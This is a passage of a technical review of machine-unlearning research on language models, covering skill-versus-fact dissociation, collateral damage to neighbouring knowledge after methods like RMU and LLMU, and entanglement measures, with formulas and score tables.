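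They also found that removing algorithms harmed programming more than removing most individual languages did. Because they had written each exercise in four programming languages and in pseudocode, they concluded that the model understands the logic of an algorithm independently of any language. However, the 17 copies have very similar scores, whether the missing subject is binary search or recursion. The scores would probably vary more if each copy had lost a different piece of knowledge. The forget sets all shared the format of a LeetCode exercise, and gradient ascent may have taught the model to avoid giving that kind of answer.

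The results for individual languages strengthen this suspicion. As expected, removing Python reduced both programming scores to almost nothing. But removing HTML, the markup language of web pages, cut MBPP to 0.8% and left HumanEval at 14.6%, while removing GitHub left MBPP at 14.4% and cut HumanEval to 1.2%. A model that can write Python for one test and not the other has probably not lost its knowledge of Python. The MBPP prompts included a worked example and the HumanEval prompts did not, so a model that mishandles one kind of prompt would produce this result. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing HTML barely changed how well the model predicted a piece of Python code.

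The comparison of abilities also exaggerates the contrast between programming and knowledge, because it divides each change in score by the original score without correcting for chance. On that scale, a model that can no longer program loses 100%, but a model that has forgotten everything that MMLU tests loses only 46%, because it still gets some answers right by guessing.

### Attempts to remove one skill

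In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots targeted skills directly with selective pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter more for one dataset than for another. They report that the method is less selective on smaller models and on the Pythia family, whose abilities seem harder to separate. They also leave open whether pruning away coding removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format. The same uncertainty applies to Zhao and colleagues' results.

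In *Reveal and Release* (2025), the forget set is the model's own answers to MBPP problems, and the retain set is the training half of GSM8K. Unlearning reduced the score on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases, to zero. The model could still solve school mathematics problems, even though earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. But the retain set contained the same kind of problems as the mathematics test, and protecting one ability this way can separate it from almost any other. The experiment also compares two skills, so it doesn't test whether factual knowledge would stay when a skill is removed.

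Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, removed skills in both directions, taking mathematics from one copy of a model and Python from another. Their more successful method, Key Space Detection, records the activations inside the MLP blocks while the model reads problems of the kind to be forgotten. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of every neuron and draws a box around the typical values:

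$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

If the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the program discards the model's answer and prints a fixed message that the query is invalid. For most of the skills tested, performance fell by more than 80% on the forgotten skill and by less than 10% on other skills and MMLU.

This result reveals almost nothing about how the model does mathematics or writes code, even though its scores show the best double dissociation of all. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a gate at the end. A program that blocked every question containing the word "Python" could produce similar scores. The method does show that the two kinds of question produce distinguishable activations. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box large enough to hold the activations from nearly all the mathematics questions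 contained none from the coding questions. This separation reflects differences between the questions as much as between the skills, since a word problem about apples is worded very differently from a request for a Python function.

Their other method, Neuron Adjust, does interfere with the computation. When a neuron's value is more typical of the unwanted skill than of the retained one, the method usually shifts it towards values typical of the retained skill. Li, Sun and Weng rate it only partly successful at preserving general ability. For both methods, they ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so the dissociations look cleaner than they would in a typical run.

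Xu and colleagues list a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the typical failure when unlearning is meant to make a model safer. Key Space Detection is meant to leave the skill recoverable, and switching off the gate restores it immediately.

A tendency to write abuse is not a skill in the same sense as programming, but it offers another contrast with factual knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge and toxic language from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied the objective designed for hazardous knowledge to toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to find the direction in the activations that distinguishes toxic text. If $w_l$ is the direction at layer $l$ and $h_l$ the activation at the last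 token of a toxic passage, their forget term is

$$\sum_{l} (h_l \cdot w_l)^2$$

which is smallest when the activations have no component along any of those directions. Updating nine layers in this way reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

Atil and colleagues argue that removing hazardous knowledge and reducing toxicity need different methods because models represent knowledge and toxicity differently. The toxicity directions varied a good deal between layers, which would make it hard to reduce toxicity with a method aimed at a single layer. To show a double dissociation, though, they would have needed to measure toxicity in the models that had lost hazardous knowledge, and hazardous knowledge in the less toxic models. They tested both sets of models for side effects only on MMLU. Their method for removing hazardous knowledge also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where its combined score for forgetting and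 general ability was zero, meaning that MMLU had fallen to about chance.

### Does arithmetic behave like a fact?

All these studies treat mathematics as a skill, but much of arithmetic could rely on memory. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 = 56 and calculate only larger products. If a language model does the same, removing its stored facts should also harm its arithmetic.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found this in OLMo-2 7B (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They used loss curvature, which measures how sharply the prediction error rises as the weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is higher for a direction that many texts use than for one that serves only a single memorised passage, because the shared direction has moderate curvature for all the texts that use it, while the other has high curvature for its one passage and almost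 none for other texts.

To estimate these averages, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For a weight matrix $W$, let $A$ be the average of $aa^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, and $G$ the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the error gradient on its output side. If $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, then

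$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

and the curvature of each component is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. They edited two of the matrices in each MLP block of layers 23 to 25.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
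| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text word for word | 3–16% |

This is better evidence of separability than most unlearning provides, because no retain term protected logical reasoning. However, Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by trying several settings to balance reduced recitation against general performance. The percentages are also not corrected for chance. A model that scores 60% on true-or-false questions and keeps 95% of that score falls to 57%, losing 30% of its accuracy above chance. The percentages may understate losses of this kind on some of the logic tests.

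The edit impaired arithmetic even where the surrounding reasoning stayed intact. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed (26.1% to 26.3%). The activations fit this pattern, since simple sums relied more on the low-curvature components than ordinary text did. Memorised passages and trivia questions also tended to rely more on them.

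In this experiment, arithmetic behaved like stored facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised machinery that few other tasks use. Either would have low average curvature. The edit barely affected common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Comparing common and rare sums in the same way might help to decide between the two explanations. If the model has memorised its sums, familiar ones such as 25 + 25 should survive much better than 37 + 48, whereas damage to a general procedure should affect both.

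Zhao and colleagues' results only appear to conflict with the other study's, because the two studies separate different things. The GSM8K score fell when they removed algorithms and rose slightly, to 17.4%, when they removed Wikipedia. Wikipedia contains little arithmetic, so a model can lose what it learned there and still remember its multiplication tables. GSM8K requires planning as well as calculation, and damage to either lowers the score. Arithmetic alone is a better target for removal, and other researchers have removed it by training a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one.

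The curvature edit damages facts and arithmetic more than logic. The opposite effect would be hard to produce, because deleting the high-curvature components would also remove most of the model's other abilities. Facts and arithmetic might therefore just be more fragile than logic. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

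### The nearest case to a double dissociation

The best candidate for removing a skill while keeping factual knowledge comes from Zhao and colleagues' full table of scores, which includes one copy of the model with divide-and-conquer algorithms removed and another with Wikipedia removed. The copy with GitHub removed, also in the table, is relevant too. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Original | Without divide and conquer | Without Wikipedia | Without GitHub |
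|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 17.0 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 23.7 | 22.3 | 7.1 | 17.7 |
| RACE, middle school (reading) | 40.4 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 31.3 |

Of the first two copies, the one without Wikipedia is far better at programming, and the one without the algorithms is far better at answering questions in many languages. This meets Shallice's requirement, because a difference in overall severity cannot explain it. All 17 algorithm copies show the same pattern when compared with the Wikipedia copy, so the result does not depend on choosing one favorable pair.

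It is much less clear that the copy without Wikipedia lost facts. TyDiQA covers many languages, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia helps a model connect one language with another, so the test may not measure factual knowledge alone. NaturalQuestions avoids this problem because its factual questions are all in English. On that test, the copy without Wikipedia scored 11.0% and the copy without divide and conquer scored 16.6%, so the crossover holds. But the copy without GitHub scored 1.0%, and GitHub's code is unlikely to have taught the model more general knowledge than Wikipedia did. More likely, that copy stopped giving short answers in the expected form, and the copy without Wikipedia may have had a milder version of the same problem.

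Removing books gives slightly better evidence that a model can lose factual knowledge while keeping a skill. The copy without books kept programming scores near the original level but scored 46.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 64.2% for the copy without divide and conquer. Badly formatted answers are less likely to affect scores on multiple-choice questions. However, the copy without books scored only 25.1% on RACE, a reading comprehension test, which is chance level, so it may have had trouble understanding the questions.

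No pair of results from one model therefore meets the full standard. The scores cross over, but the tests do not isolate a skill on one side and factual knowledge on the other. Reading the failed answers would be an easy way to improve on this evidence. The algorithm copies have kept the skill if they write sensible programs in the wrong format, and the Wikipedia copy has kept the facts if it gives correct answers in long sentences.

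Even a clean result might not apply to stronger models. Zhao and colleagues argue that they can infer the effects on larger models from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. But those laws estimate overall prediction error, and two models with the same error could divide their abilities differently. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B solved only 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its programming may have relied on a few familiar patterns that a small change could disrupt. A model that can build large programs probably has many ways to reach a correct answer, and its programming might be either harder to remove or more closely tied to the rest of its knowledge.

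## How much neighbouring knowledge is lost?

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to its target. When Zhao and colleagues removed mathematics, for example, physics suffered much more than linguistics. But a model can lose a whole neighbouring subject while its scores on the usual tests hardly change, so the measured loss depends heavily on how researchers test for it.

### The subjects next to the target

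Li and colleagues picked out four MMLU subjects as close to their targets: college biology and virology for hazardous biology, and college computer science and computer security for hazardous cybersecurity. RMU removed 97% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance score in virology but only 11% in college biology. CUT, the earlier version of RMU, had much the same effect on biology, and its results also include computer security. The last column is calculated from the scores.

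| Test | Before CUT (%) | After CUT (%) | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 89% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 108% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 101% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 34% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 4% |

A loss above 100% means the score fell below chance. Li and colleagues concede that the method "unlearns too much" in both virology and computer security. Virology lost all of its above-chance score, while computer security kept about two thirds, even though the targeted cybersecurity knowledge was gone. The difference may be because the biology forget set consists of research papers, while the cybersecurity set comes from GitHub and may have less in common with exam questions on security.

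The overall score hides these losses because MMLU pools roughly 14,000 questions from 57 subjects, as *ICCU* (2026) describes. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ of the $N$ questions and the model's accuracy on it is $a_s$, the overall score is

$$A = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\, a_s$$

A subject of average size has a weight of 1/57 in the overall score. At that weight, RMU's 26.5-point drop in virology lowers the score by only 0.46 points, about half of the one-point fall that Li and colleagues reported. A medical student who uses the model only for virology would still notice the whole drop.

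A one-point fall in the overall score is also smaller than the fall for most combinations of model and method. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, on Zephyr and a Llama model. Nearly every combination lost more than 5% on both MMLU and MT-Bench. The exception was Zephyr with RMU and the WMDP forget set, the combination Li and colleagues had published. RMU raised the Llama model's perplexity on ordinary web text from 13.6 to 16.5 when the target was WMDP, and to 38.6 when the target was a separate biology dataset.

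### Harmless questions that the model can no longer answer

MMLU's virology questions cover only one neighbouring subject, and the model answers them with a single letter. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead asked for written answers to a wide range of harmless questions. They call a question a *knowledge hole* if it meets four conditions:

1. The question is valid and well formed.
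2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition is there to exclude knowledge that the model was supposed to lose.

Ko and colleagues used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They took 200 passages from the biology forget set, picked five keywords from each, and had a language model write a harmless question, called an *adjacent* prompt, around each keyword. If a forget-set passage explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent prompt might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then removed badly formed questions and any question that a forget-set passage could help to answer. Only 105 of the 1,000 prompts were left, probably because the research papers in the forget set contain a lot of ordinary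 biology.

GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless reply. None of the original model's answers received a 1, but 48 of the unlearned model's 105 answers did (45.7%). Unlearning lowered the model's MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4%, and its score on ARC-easy, a test of school science, only from 81.3% to 81.2%.

Ko and colleagues also tested three methods based on output probabilities, on a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The forget set for these was 50 harmful questions and answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons. The table gives the results on adjacent prompts, and the fourth column is calculated from the others.

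| Method | Average grade, before and after | Answers graded 1 | Average of the other answers | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.4 | 58.5, 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 | 53.5, 51.6 |
| LLMU | 7.3, 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.0 | 53.5, 51.2 |
| NPO with a retain term | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% | 4.9 | 53.5, 53.6 |

After RMU, almost half of the answers collapsed, and the rest were nearly as good as before. One would expect this pattern from a method that either scrambles the activations for a text or leaves them alone. After LLMU and NPO, many of the surviving answers were noticeably worse than before. But RMU was tested with a different model and forget set, so one can't tell from the table which method is most precise.

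A grade of 1 doesn't prove that the model has lost the relevant fact. On a five-point scale, the RMU model's fluency on these prompts fell from 4.8 to 2.9, and its accuracy fell about as far, from 4.9 to 3.0. Someone who knows no virology can still write a grammatical wrong answer, which means many of these failures are breakdowns in writing. The near-chance score on MMLU virology is better evidence about the knowledge itself, because the model only had to choose a letter.

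The amount of damage also depends on when unlearning stops. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4% of the model's answers on the forget set were still harmful, or about two of the 50. Its answers to adjacent prompts averaged 7.0, and 0.6% of them received a 1. By step 740 the harmful answers were gone, but the average on adjacent prompts had dropped to 3.4 and 38.5% of the answers received a 1. Nearly all of the collateral loss therefore occurred while the last few harmful answers were being removed, and a developer who tolerated two failures in 50 would have reported almost no damage to neighbouring knowledge.

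The results also depend partly on chance. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the weights, the average grade was 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 2. The RMU result comes from a single unlearned model, so another run with the same settings could have given a noticeably different percentage.

### The search for more failures

Adjacent prompts can only reveal damage close to the forget set. To find damage farther away, Ko and colleagues trained a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward.

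The question-writing model starts from a seed prompt, based on either the forget set or the retain set, and produces a new question $q$. The unlearned model gives an answer $r$, and a judge scores the pair. The score $J(q,r)$ is 0 if the question is invalid and 10 if the question is valid but the answer is gibberish. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 9, and is higher for worse answers. The reward is

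$$J(q,r) + \lambda_{1} N_{\text{wording}}(q) + \lambda_{2} N_{\text{meaning}}(q)$$

where the two $N$ terms reward variety in wording and in meaning. Without them, the question writer could earn full marks by repeating one question that works. Two more terms keep it from drifting too far from ordinary language or settling on too few outputs.

Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that had scored 10, which left 1,627 for RMU. The filter used on the adjacent prompts reduced these to 359, and dropping questions that were too similar left 75. The unlearned model received the lowest grade on 74 of the 75, or 98.7%, the paper's headline figure.

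Every question in the set had already produced gibberish once, so a failure rate of nearly 100% shows that the failures are consistent, not that the model fails nearly every ordinary question. Estimating the rate for ordinary questions would require at least including all the questions that the search tried and discarded. The 45.7% on adjacent prompts is much more informative because Ko and colleagues wrote those prompts without consulting the unlearned model. But they built the prompts from words in pathogen papers, so that figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary users either.

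The search is more useful for showing where the failures are. For RMU, nearly all the questions it found were about subjects such as viruses, vaccines and the spread of disease, although some of its seed prompts came from unrelated Wikipedia articles. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model replied with disconnected fragments. For the other three methods, the search found failures on cooking, folklore and entertainment. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here".

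RMU's collateral damage therefore seems to stay close to its target. This is better evidence than a steady MMLU average that the target is separable from distant subjects, but it isn't conclusive. Ko and colleagues suggest that the search may have concentrated on nearby questions because those were the easiest way to earn a reward. If so, it could have missed rarer failures elsewhere.

This approach also uses different questions for each unlearned model, which makes the results hard to compare. A benchmark with the same neighbour questions for every model avoids that problem. One candidate is RWKU, published by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues in 2024, which Ko and colleagues cite as earlier work on how forgetting affects neighbouring knowledge. But developers can protect the knowledge a fixed test covers and miss losses elsewhere.

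### Attempts to repair the damage

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it failed after unlearning. Ordinary training on these questions raised the average grade on adjacent prompts from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of the answers on the forget set became harmful again. When they trained the model to match the original model's output on the same questions, 90% of the answers on the forget set became harmful, although the training questions were harmless.

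They then added the failed questions to the retain set and ran unlearning again from the original model. The original retain set had contained only questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each new set held 117 TruthfulQA questions, 600 questions from the latest search and 100 adjacent prompts. They repeated this three times, each time unlearning until no answer on the forget set was harmful.

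| Unlearned model | Adjacent prompts graded 1 | Newly found questions graded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original retain set | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| First repair | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Second repair | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Third repair | 27.6% | 91.7% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing old holes opens new ones. The last column is weak support for this, because it again includes only questions that the search selected for failing. The search would probably produce a figure near 90% however many holes were left, as long as it could still find some. The results on adjacent prompts are also hard to interpret. They were worse after the second repair than with no repair, even though its retain set included 100 of these prompts, and some of this variation may be chance.

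After the first repair, the model still received the lowest grade on 62% of the 600 questions added to its retain set, down from about 90%. LLMU could not remove every harmful answer and still preserve even the answers it was explicitly trained to keep. Ko and colleagues did not run these repairs with RMU, which might have done better.

### Finding the damage without a test

All of these approaches depend on someone, or some model, asking the right question. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, instead compared the activations of the original and unlearned models directly, to predict which subjects had suffered. They gave both models the same general text, about 200 million tokens, and recorded the activations at layer 14. Let $a_b$ be the original model's activation for a token and $a_f$ the unlearned model's. An encoder converts the pair into one long vector $z$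 of roughly 100,000 entries, nearly all of them zero, and two decoders reconstruct the activations from it:

$$\hat{a}_b = z\,D_b, \qquad \hat{a}_f = z\,D_f$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. The matching row of each decoder gives the feature's contribution to that model's activations. If a row is much shorter in $D_f$ than in $D_b$, unlearning has weakened the feature. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. The method then reduces that description to a subject label.

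Kassem and colleagues tested this on three models after RMU had removed the hazardous knowledge. They checked the labels against the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. Accuracy was 96% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 47% for choosing subjects at random. Their abstract gives a lower maximum of 95%. They report that retraining on the passages that activated the affected features partly reversed the side effects.

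These accuracies are surprisingly high given how noisy MMLU results are for single subjects. An average subject has about 250 questions, so a change of two or three points can easily be chance, and the model probably lost nothing in some of the subjects where its score fell. Accuracy also depends on how large a fall has to be to count. The method's main advantage is that it needs neither the forget set nor a test for each subject, so it could flag damage in areas that MMLU doesn't cover.

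MNEME can be used only after unlearning. Ko and colleagues argue that, before unlearning, developers should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it. A developer could try to predict this with the gradient formula given earlier, by computing the gradient for each text in a harmless sample and finding those whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the forget set's. But the formula holds only for a small step, and the sudden damage LLMU caused between steps 600 and 740 suggests that a prediction made at the start could be badly wrong by the end.

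### Neighbours in wording

A harmless question can resemble the forget set in wording as well as in subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that accept images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The forget set was 6,128 unsafe questions about pictures, with answers, on subjects such as weapons and fraud.

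To create the test prompts, GPT-4o first removed the harmful content from forget-set answers and kept only the form, such as a numbered list of steps or a phrase like "pack tightly into". It then applied that form to harmless tasks, such as making a bath bomb or opening a stubborn jar. The resulting 800 prompts shared wording patterns with the forget set but not its subjects.

RMU reduced LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 65% to zero. LLaVA's score on MMVet, a general test of questions about images, rose slightly, from 23.8 to 25.3. But the average quality of its answers to the harmless prompts fell from 7.2 to 1.5 on a ten-point scale. In Qwen, RMU lowered this average from 7.2 to 1.2. You et al. describe such damage as a systematic result of current methods, but gradient ascent with a KL term left Qwen's answer quality almost unchanged at 7.1. That run also failed to remove anything,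 since the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 25%.

If a model can no longer explain how to open a jar after unlearning, the method probably responded to features that harmful instructions share with all instructions, rather than removing the model's knowledge of jars. This makes the results from Ko and colleagues harder to interpret, because their adjacent prompts contain words from the forget set. Those words, rather than the subject's closeness to hazardous biology, may have caused some of the 48 failures. A simple check would be to ask the same harmless question with and without the technical terms.

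You and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They use a reference model trained only on the retain set to find the two main directions in the activations for each forget-set answer, which they assume represent general sentence patterns. They remove these directions before computing the forget term, so that unlearning acts mostly on what is left. They also mask names and other specific terms in forget-set answers and train the model to predict the ordinary words. In LLaVA, this brought answer quality back to 7.1 with no harmful answers. In Qwen, quality also stayed high, but the rate of harmful answers rose from the original 17% to 80%. This method therefore separated form from content in LLaVA but not in Qwen.

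### Where does the target end?

Any figure for collateral loss depends on which knowledge counts as the target. Li and colleagues divide biology into three levels. They want to keep general biology, such as the function of mitochondria, and prevent access to instructions for making a bioweapon. Their unlearning is meant to remove the level in between, which is expert knowledge such as advanced virology and is what WMDP tests.

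Unlearning therefore targets some legitimate science by design. WMDP covers viral vectors, for example, which doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues intended to remove this knowledge, though a gene-therapy researcher would consider it a serious loss. They suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model. They also decided against unlearning chemistry because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

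Ko and colleagues instead count a question as testing neighbouring knowledge only if the forget set doesn't contain the answer. For instance, they exclude any question about what COVID-19 is if a forget-set paper defines it, even though the answer is harmless and widely known. This rule and the check for badly formed questions together removed 895 of the 1,000 adjacent prompts for RMU. If the model also failed on many of those, it lost more harmless knowledge in absolute terms than the 48 failures indicate.

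The unlearning target can also include harmless knowledge by mistake. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, examined a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files. If the sample is representative, about 300 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions are harmless, although other raters might judge them differently.

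A perfectly precise method would leave those answers intact, so the ideal score after unlearning is above 25%. If a model answers a share $b$ of the harmless questions correctly and guesses the rest of the test, its expected score is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + b \times 20}{128}$$

Easley and Farquhar's model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it did equally well on the harmless questions, the ideal score after unlearning would be about 30%. They think it probably did better, because the harmless questions tend to be more basic. If it answered all of them correctly, the ideal score would be about 37%. Their method brought the score to 37%, so the higher estimate makes it look better.

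When a method lowers such a model's score to 25%, part of the apparent success is collateral loss. Of the 33 points lost, 5 to 12 come from harmless questions, or between about a sixth and a third of the measured forgetting. CUT's result for Zephyr-7B, 24.9%, is below even the ideal score of 28% calculated from that model's weaker starting point. RMU's 28.2% is almost exactly the ideal, but the model could have reached it by forgetting harmless answers and keeping some dangerous ones.

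The problem is likely to be worse for stronger models. Nearly all the tests of neighbouring knowledge described here used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which already miss some basic questions. A current commercial model would probably answer all 20 harmless questions correctly, so a score near chance on WMDP cybersecurity would mean it had lost the harmless knowledge along with the dangerous.

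## Do these losses come from shared structure or from the method?

After RMU removes hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, the model does little better than guessing on ordinary virology questions. One explanation is that harmless virology and bioweapons research both require knowing how a virus enters a cell. If the model uses the same representation for both, removing the hazardous knowledge will also damage the harmless knowledge. Another explanation is that RMU is too crude. It may respond to surface cues such as virus names, or damage knowledge it could have left intact. The loss is evidence about how the model organises its knowledge if overlap is responsible, but mostly evidence about RMU if the method is.

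Both explanations could be partly right. Four tests help to separate them:

| Test | Expected result if overlap causes the loss | Expected result if the method causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply different methods to one model | The same neighbours suffer each time | The damage changes with the method |
| Apply one method to models with more or less overlap | More overlap brings more damage | The damage stays about the same |
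| Reword the harmless question | The model still fails | The model fails with some wordings only |
| Train briefly on unrelated text | The loss remains | Much of the lost performance returns |

Agreement between unlearning methods is evidence of shared structure only if the methods work differently. For example, RMU and its predecessor CUT both severely damaged performance on virology, but they are nearly the same method.

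### Measuring overlap

An early measure of entanglement came from image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, used the embedding of each image, which is the vector a classifier computes just before it chooses a label. Let $\phi_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ the average embeddings of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $S$, and $\mu$ the average over all the images. The entanglement score is

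$$\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The top of the fraction measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart the sets are. For two sets of equal size, each with a spread of 1, the score is 2 if their averages are 2 apart and 200 if they are 0.2 apart.

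The paper compared forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, these scores averaged about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse at high entanglement than at low, judged by how closely the model's accuracy matched that of a control model never trained on the forgotten images. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images did especially badly, perhaps because the model also learned to mislabel retained images with similar embeddings.

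But the three forget sets contained different images, and some may have been harder to forget for other reasons. For instance, the same paper found that images a model has memorised are harder to unlearn. A stricter test would keep the forget set and method the same and change only the model.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues ran this stricter test on language models. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens in total. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the tokens. They used an "adjacent" group of articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science only for testing, and put everything else in the retain set.

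Wybitul and colleagues varied the separation using SGTM, which steers biology into a small reserved part of the network. One model had ordinary training throughout. The others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Scattering the SGTM steps through training would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages. A developer would normally delete the reserved part afterwards, but they left it in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

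They then checked whether the models really differed in entanglement. For each pair of subject groups, they sampled 1,024 test passages, averaged each passage's final-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1. This turned each group into a cloud of points, and they compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them, like the score for image classifiers.
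- Maximum mean discrepancy compares similarity within and between clouds. If $x$ and $x'$ are points from one cloud, $y$ and $y'$ are points from the other, and $k$ is a similarity that shrinks with distance, it is $\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$. Two identical distributions give zero.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto a line, pairs the points in order along it and averages the squared gaps. Wybitul and colleagues averaged the result over 512 random lines.

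By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a more separated one. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared the adjacent subjects with the retain set, both of which SGTM had treated the same way. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect this happened because medical and similar articles contain unlabelled biology.

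They applied WGA, WDR and RMU to every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds per setting. They compared the models at the point where the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much more the model without SGTM lost than the most separated models did.

| Method | Retain cost | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
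| WDR | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping standard errors | Slightly higher, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear difference |

This is good evidence that overlap causes some collateral loss, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. Taken at face value, a ratio of 4 means that whatever SGTM changed accounts for three quarters of WGA's collateral loss in the ordinary model, and a ratio of 1.3 means that it accounts for just under a quarter of WDR's. The contrast is plausible, since WDR pushes all the weights away from their old values and would do much of its damage no matter where the model stored its biology knowledge.

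The RMU results are less consistent. The model with 20% SGTM did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although it belonged to the more entangled group. RMU's effect on retained text was also about a hundred times smaller than WDR's, and Wybitul and colleagues think its effects on the adjacent subjects were too small to rank the models. Because the virology result came from RMU, the experiment doesn't explain it.

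Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. SGTM alters the whole course of training and may change other properties of the model. It probably changes where the model stores biology, because it concentrates the subject in a few weights as well as separating it from other subjects. The study also had only one model at each level of SGTM, since the five seeds repeated only the unlearning. The models were roughly thirty times smaller than Zephyr-7B and were trained only on an encyclopedia. The factor of four could easily be different in a larger model.

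### Does overlap matter in other models?

Some evidence from larger models points to the same conclusion. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B facts about invented people and changed only how the training text presented those facts. When a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, removing individual facts was much harder than removing everything in the passage. Removing individual facts was easier when each fact had its own sentence.

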